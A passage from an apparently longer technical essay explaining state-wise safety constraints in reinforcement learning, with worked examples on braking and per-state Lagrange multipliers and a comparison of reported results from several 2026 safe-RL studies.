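A car moves 4 cells per step, can change its speed by at most 1 cell per step, and is 10 cells from a wall. If it keeps its speed, it will be 6 cells from the wall and can brake to a stop in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. If it speeds up to 5, it will be 5 cells away and need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells to stop. The planner therefore has to delete "speed up", even though the car would not hit the wall on that step.

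Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, calculate this with a function $h$ that is positive exactly in unsafe states. The smallest achievable value of the worst future violation is

$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad Q_h(s,a) = \max\big\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\big\},$$

where action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. A state is feasible if $V_h(s) \le 0$, and an action is permitted if $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$. Once the planner has deleted all other actions, an ordinary MDP remains. The best policy can then be memoryless and deterministic, since the current state determines which actions are safe.

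A learning program only has an estimate of $Q_h$. Li and colleagues' method chooses actions for their reward in states that it estimates to be feasible, and tries to reduce the worst future violation in other states. If the estimate were never wrong by more than $\eta$, the program could exclude every unsafe action by requiring an estimate of at most $-\eta$. But the error is hard to bound in practice, and their experiments use a threshold of 0, so the learned policy can still break the limit.

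Some systems add a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones as the policy runs. If the filter doesn't look far enough ahead, the system can reach a state where no safe action is left. Kushwaha and Biron list this as an open problem for methods based on barrier functions, which mark the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

### One price for each state

An overall constraint has a single multiplier that sets the penalty for a violation everywhere, while a limit that applies in every state needs a separate multiplier for each state.

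Suppose a robot comes to crossing A or crossing B, each with probability 1/2. A risky shortcut is worth 5 at A and 1 at B, and counts as one violation at either. If the average number of violations must not exceed 0.1, the best plan takes the shortcut at A with probability 0.2 and never takes it at B, which earns 0.5 on average. The corresponding penalty (Lagrange multiplier) is 5 per violation. If the limit of 0.1 applies at each crossing, the best plan takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 at both and earns 0.3 on average. The penalties are then 5 at A and 1 at B. A single penalty of 5 would rule out the shortcut at B and would not keep the risk at A within its limit.

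A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so a program can't store a separate Lagrange multiplier for each. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to calculate the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ from the state. Let $F^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted number of violations from $s$ onwards, minus any tolerance. The usual method raises the multiplier where $F^\pi(s)$ is positive and lowers it where $F^\pi(s)$ is negative.

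With a network, this often makes training unstable. The price lags behind changes in the policy, so it stays too low for a while and then rises too far. Raising it in one state also raises it in similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect without waiting for the price to adjust. They also train the network towards an explicit target,

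$$\max\big\{\lambda(s) + \rho F^\pi(s),\, 0\big\},$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. They prove that the prices converge if, among other things, the objective is concave and the violations are convex in the policy. Neural network policies generally don't satisfy these conditions, so the evidence for the practical algorithm comes from experiments.

### Experiments with learned policies

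In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether a limit on the total can hide violations at individual steps. They trained simulated robot hands on five tasks, including grasping, and limited the expected total cost of an episode to 35 and the cost of each step to 1. On two of the tasks, they also trained a version that corrected only for the total. It controlled the total but broke the step limit more often than the full method. A single step with a cost of 10 is ten times the step limit but uses less than a third of the total allowance.

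They also compared the full method with three established algorithms, LAG, P3O and CRPO, after adapting each to handle both limits. The full method achieved similar or higher success rates and rewards, with few violations of the per-step limit. Some of the other algorithms met the limit on the total but had notable per-step violations. These results come from three training runs per task.

The study's step limit also involves averaging. The method adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts any increase in it at each step, so the increases in an episode add up to its highest single-step cost. The limit applies to the expected value of this sum. If nine episodes have no cost and one has a step costing 10, the average highest cost is 1, which is within the limit. In training, Zhou and colleagues replace the average with the 95th percentile of the episodes' highest costs. This is stricter,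 but it still doesn't account for how high the costs are in the worst 5% of episodes.

Li and colleagues give figures for two tasks in which a simulated body has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps over the limit in an episode of 1,000 steps. CAL and ALGD use an overall constraint with a budget of 25, while the other three methods use limits on each state. The table shows averages over five training runs:

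| Method | Constraint | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: violations | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | overall | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | overall | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RAC | each state | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | each state | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | each state | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

Safe Score Matching almost never broke the speed limit and earned about as much reward as the methods with an overall constraint. Part of the difference in violations arises because CAL and ALGD were allowed to exceed the speed limit in 2.5% of steps. The methods also differ in other ways. RESPO, for instance, trained for ten times as many steps as the others.

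RAC shows that a limit on each state doesn't guarantee safety when the program has to learn how to meet it. On HalfCheetah, two of its five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step, which also explains its high average reward. On Swimmer, its average of 14.5 violations is within the budget of 25, but the standard deviation is 28.4. Five runs can have that average and spread only if at least one of them had more than 50 violations, twice the budget.

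Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared a single penalty weight with weights that vary by state on eight tasks, using the same underlying learning algorithm for both. The tasks included steering a simulated car to a target and pressing buttons while avoiding hazards. Training with a single weight oscillated strongly and led to severe violations in the button tasks. An earlier method with a weight for each state also oscillated, and became too cautious in those tasks. The stabilised version had the best overall combination of reward and safety. As the robot's speed increased, this version raised the weight in the area around an obstacle where the robot would no longer have room to brake.

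Of the three studies, this one uses the constraint closest to a participation constraint. In the experiments, the expected discounted number of future violations from each state could be at most 0.1. This limit has the form of an onward constraint, but a violation can only add to the cost, so the program never has to make up for an earlier loss with a later gain. The policy also depends only on the current state, so it couldn't treat drivers from H and drivers from E differently at J.

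Nobody in these tasks can leave, either. When a robot breaks a limit, the violation count goes up by 1 and the episode continues, whereas a driver with a negative onward value leaves and ends the process. A 1,000-step plan that breaks the participation constraint only at the first step loses every driver, even though its violation rate is 0.1%.
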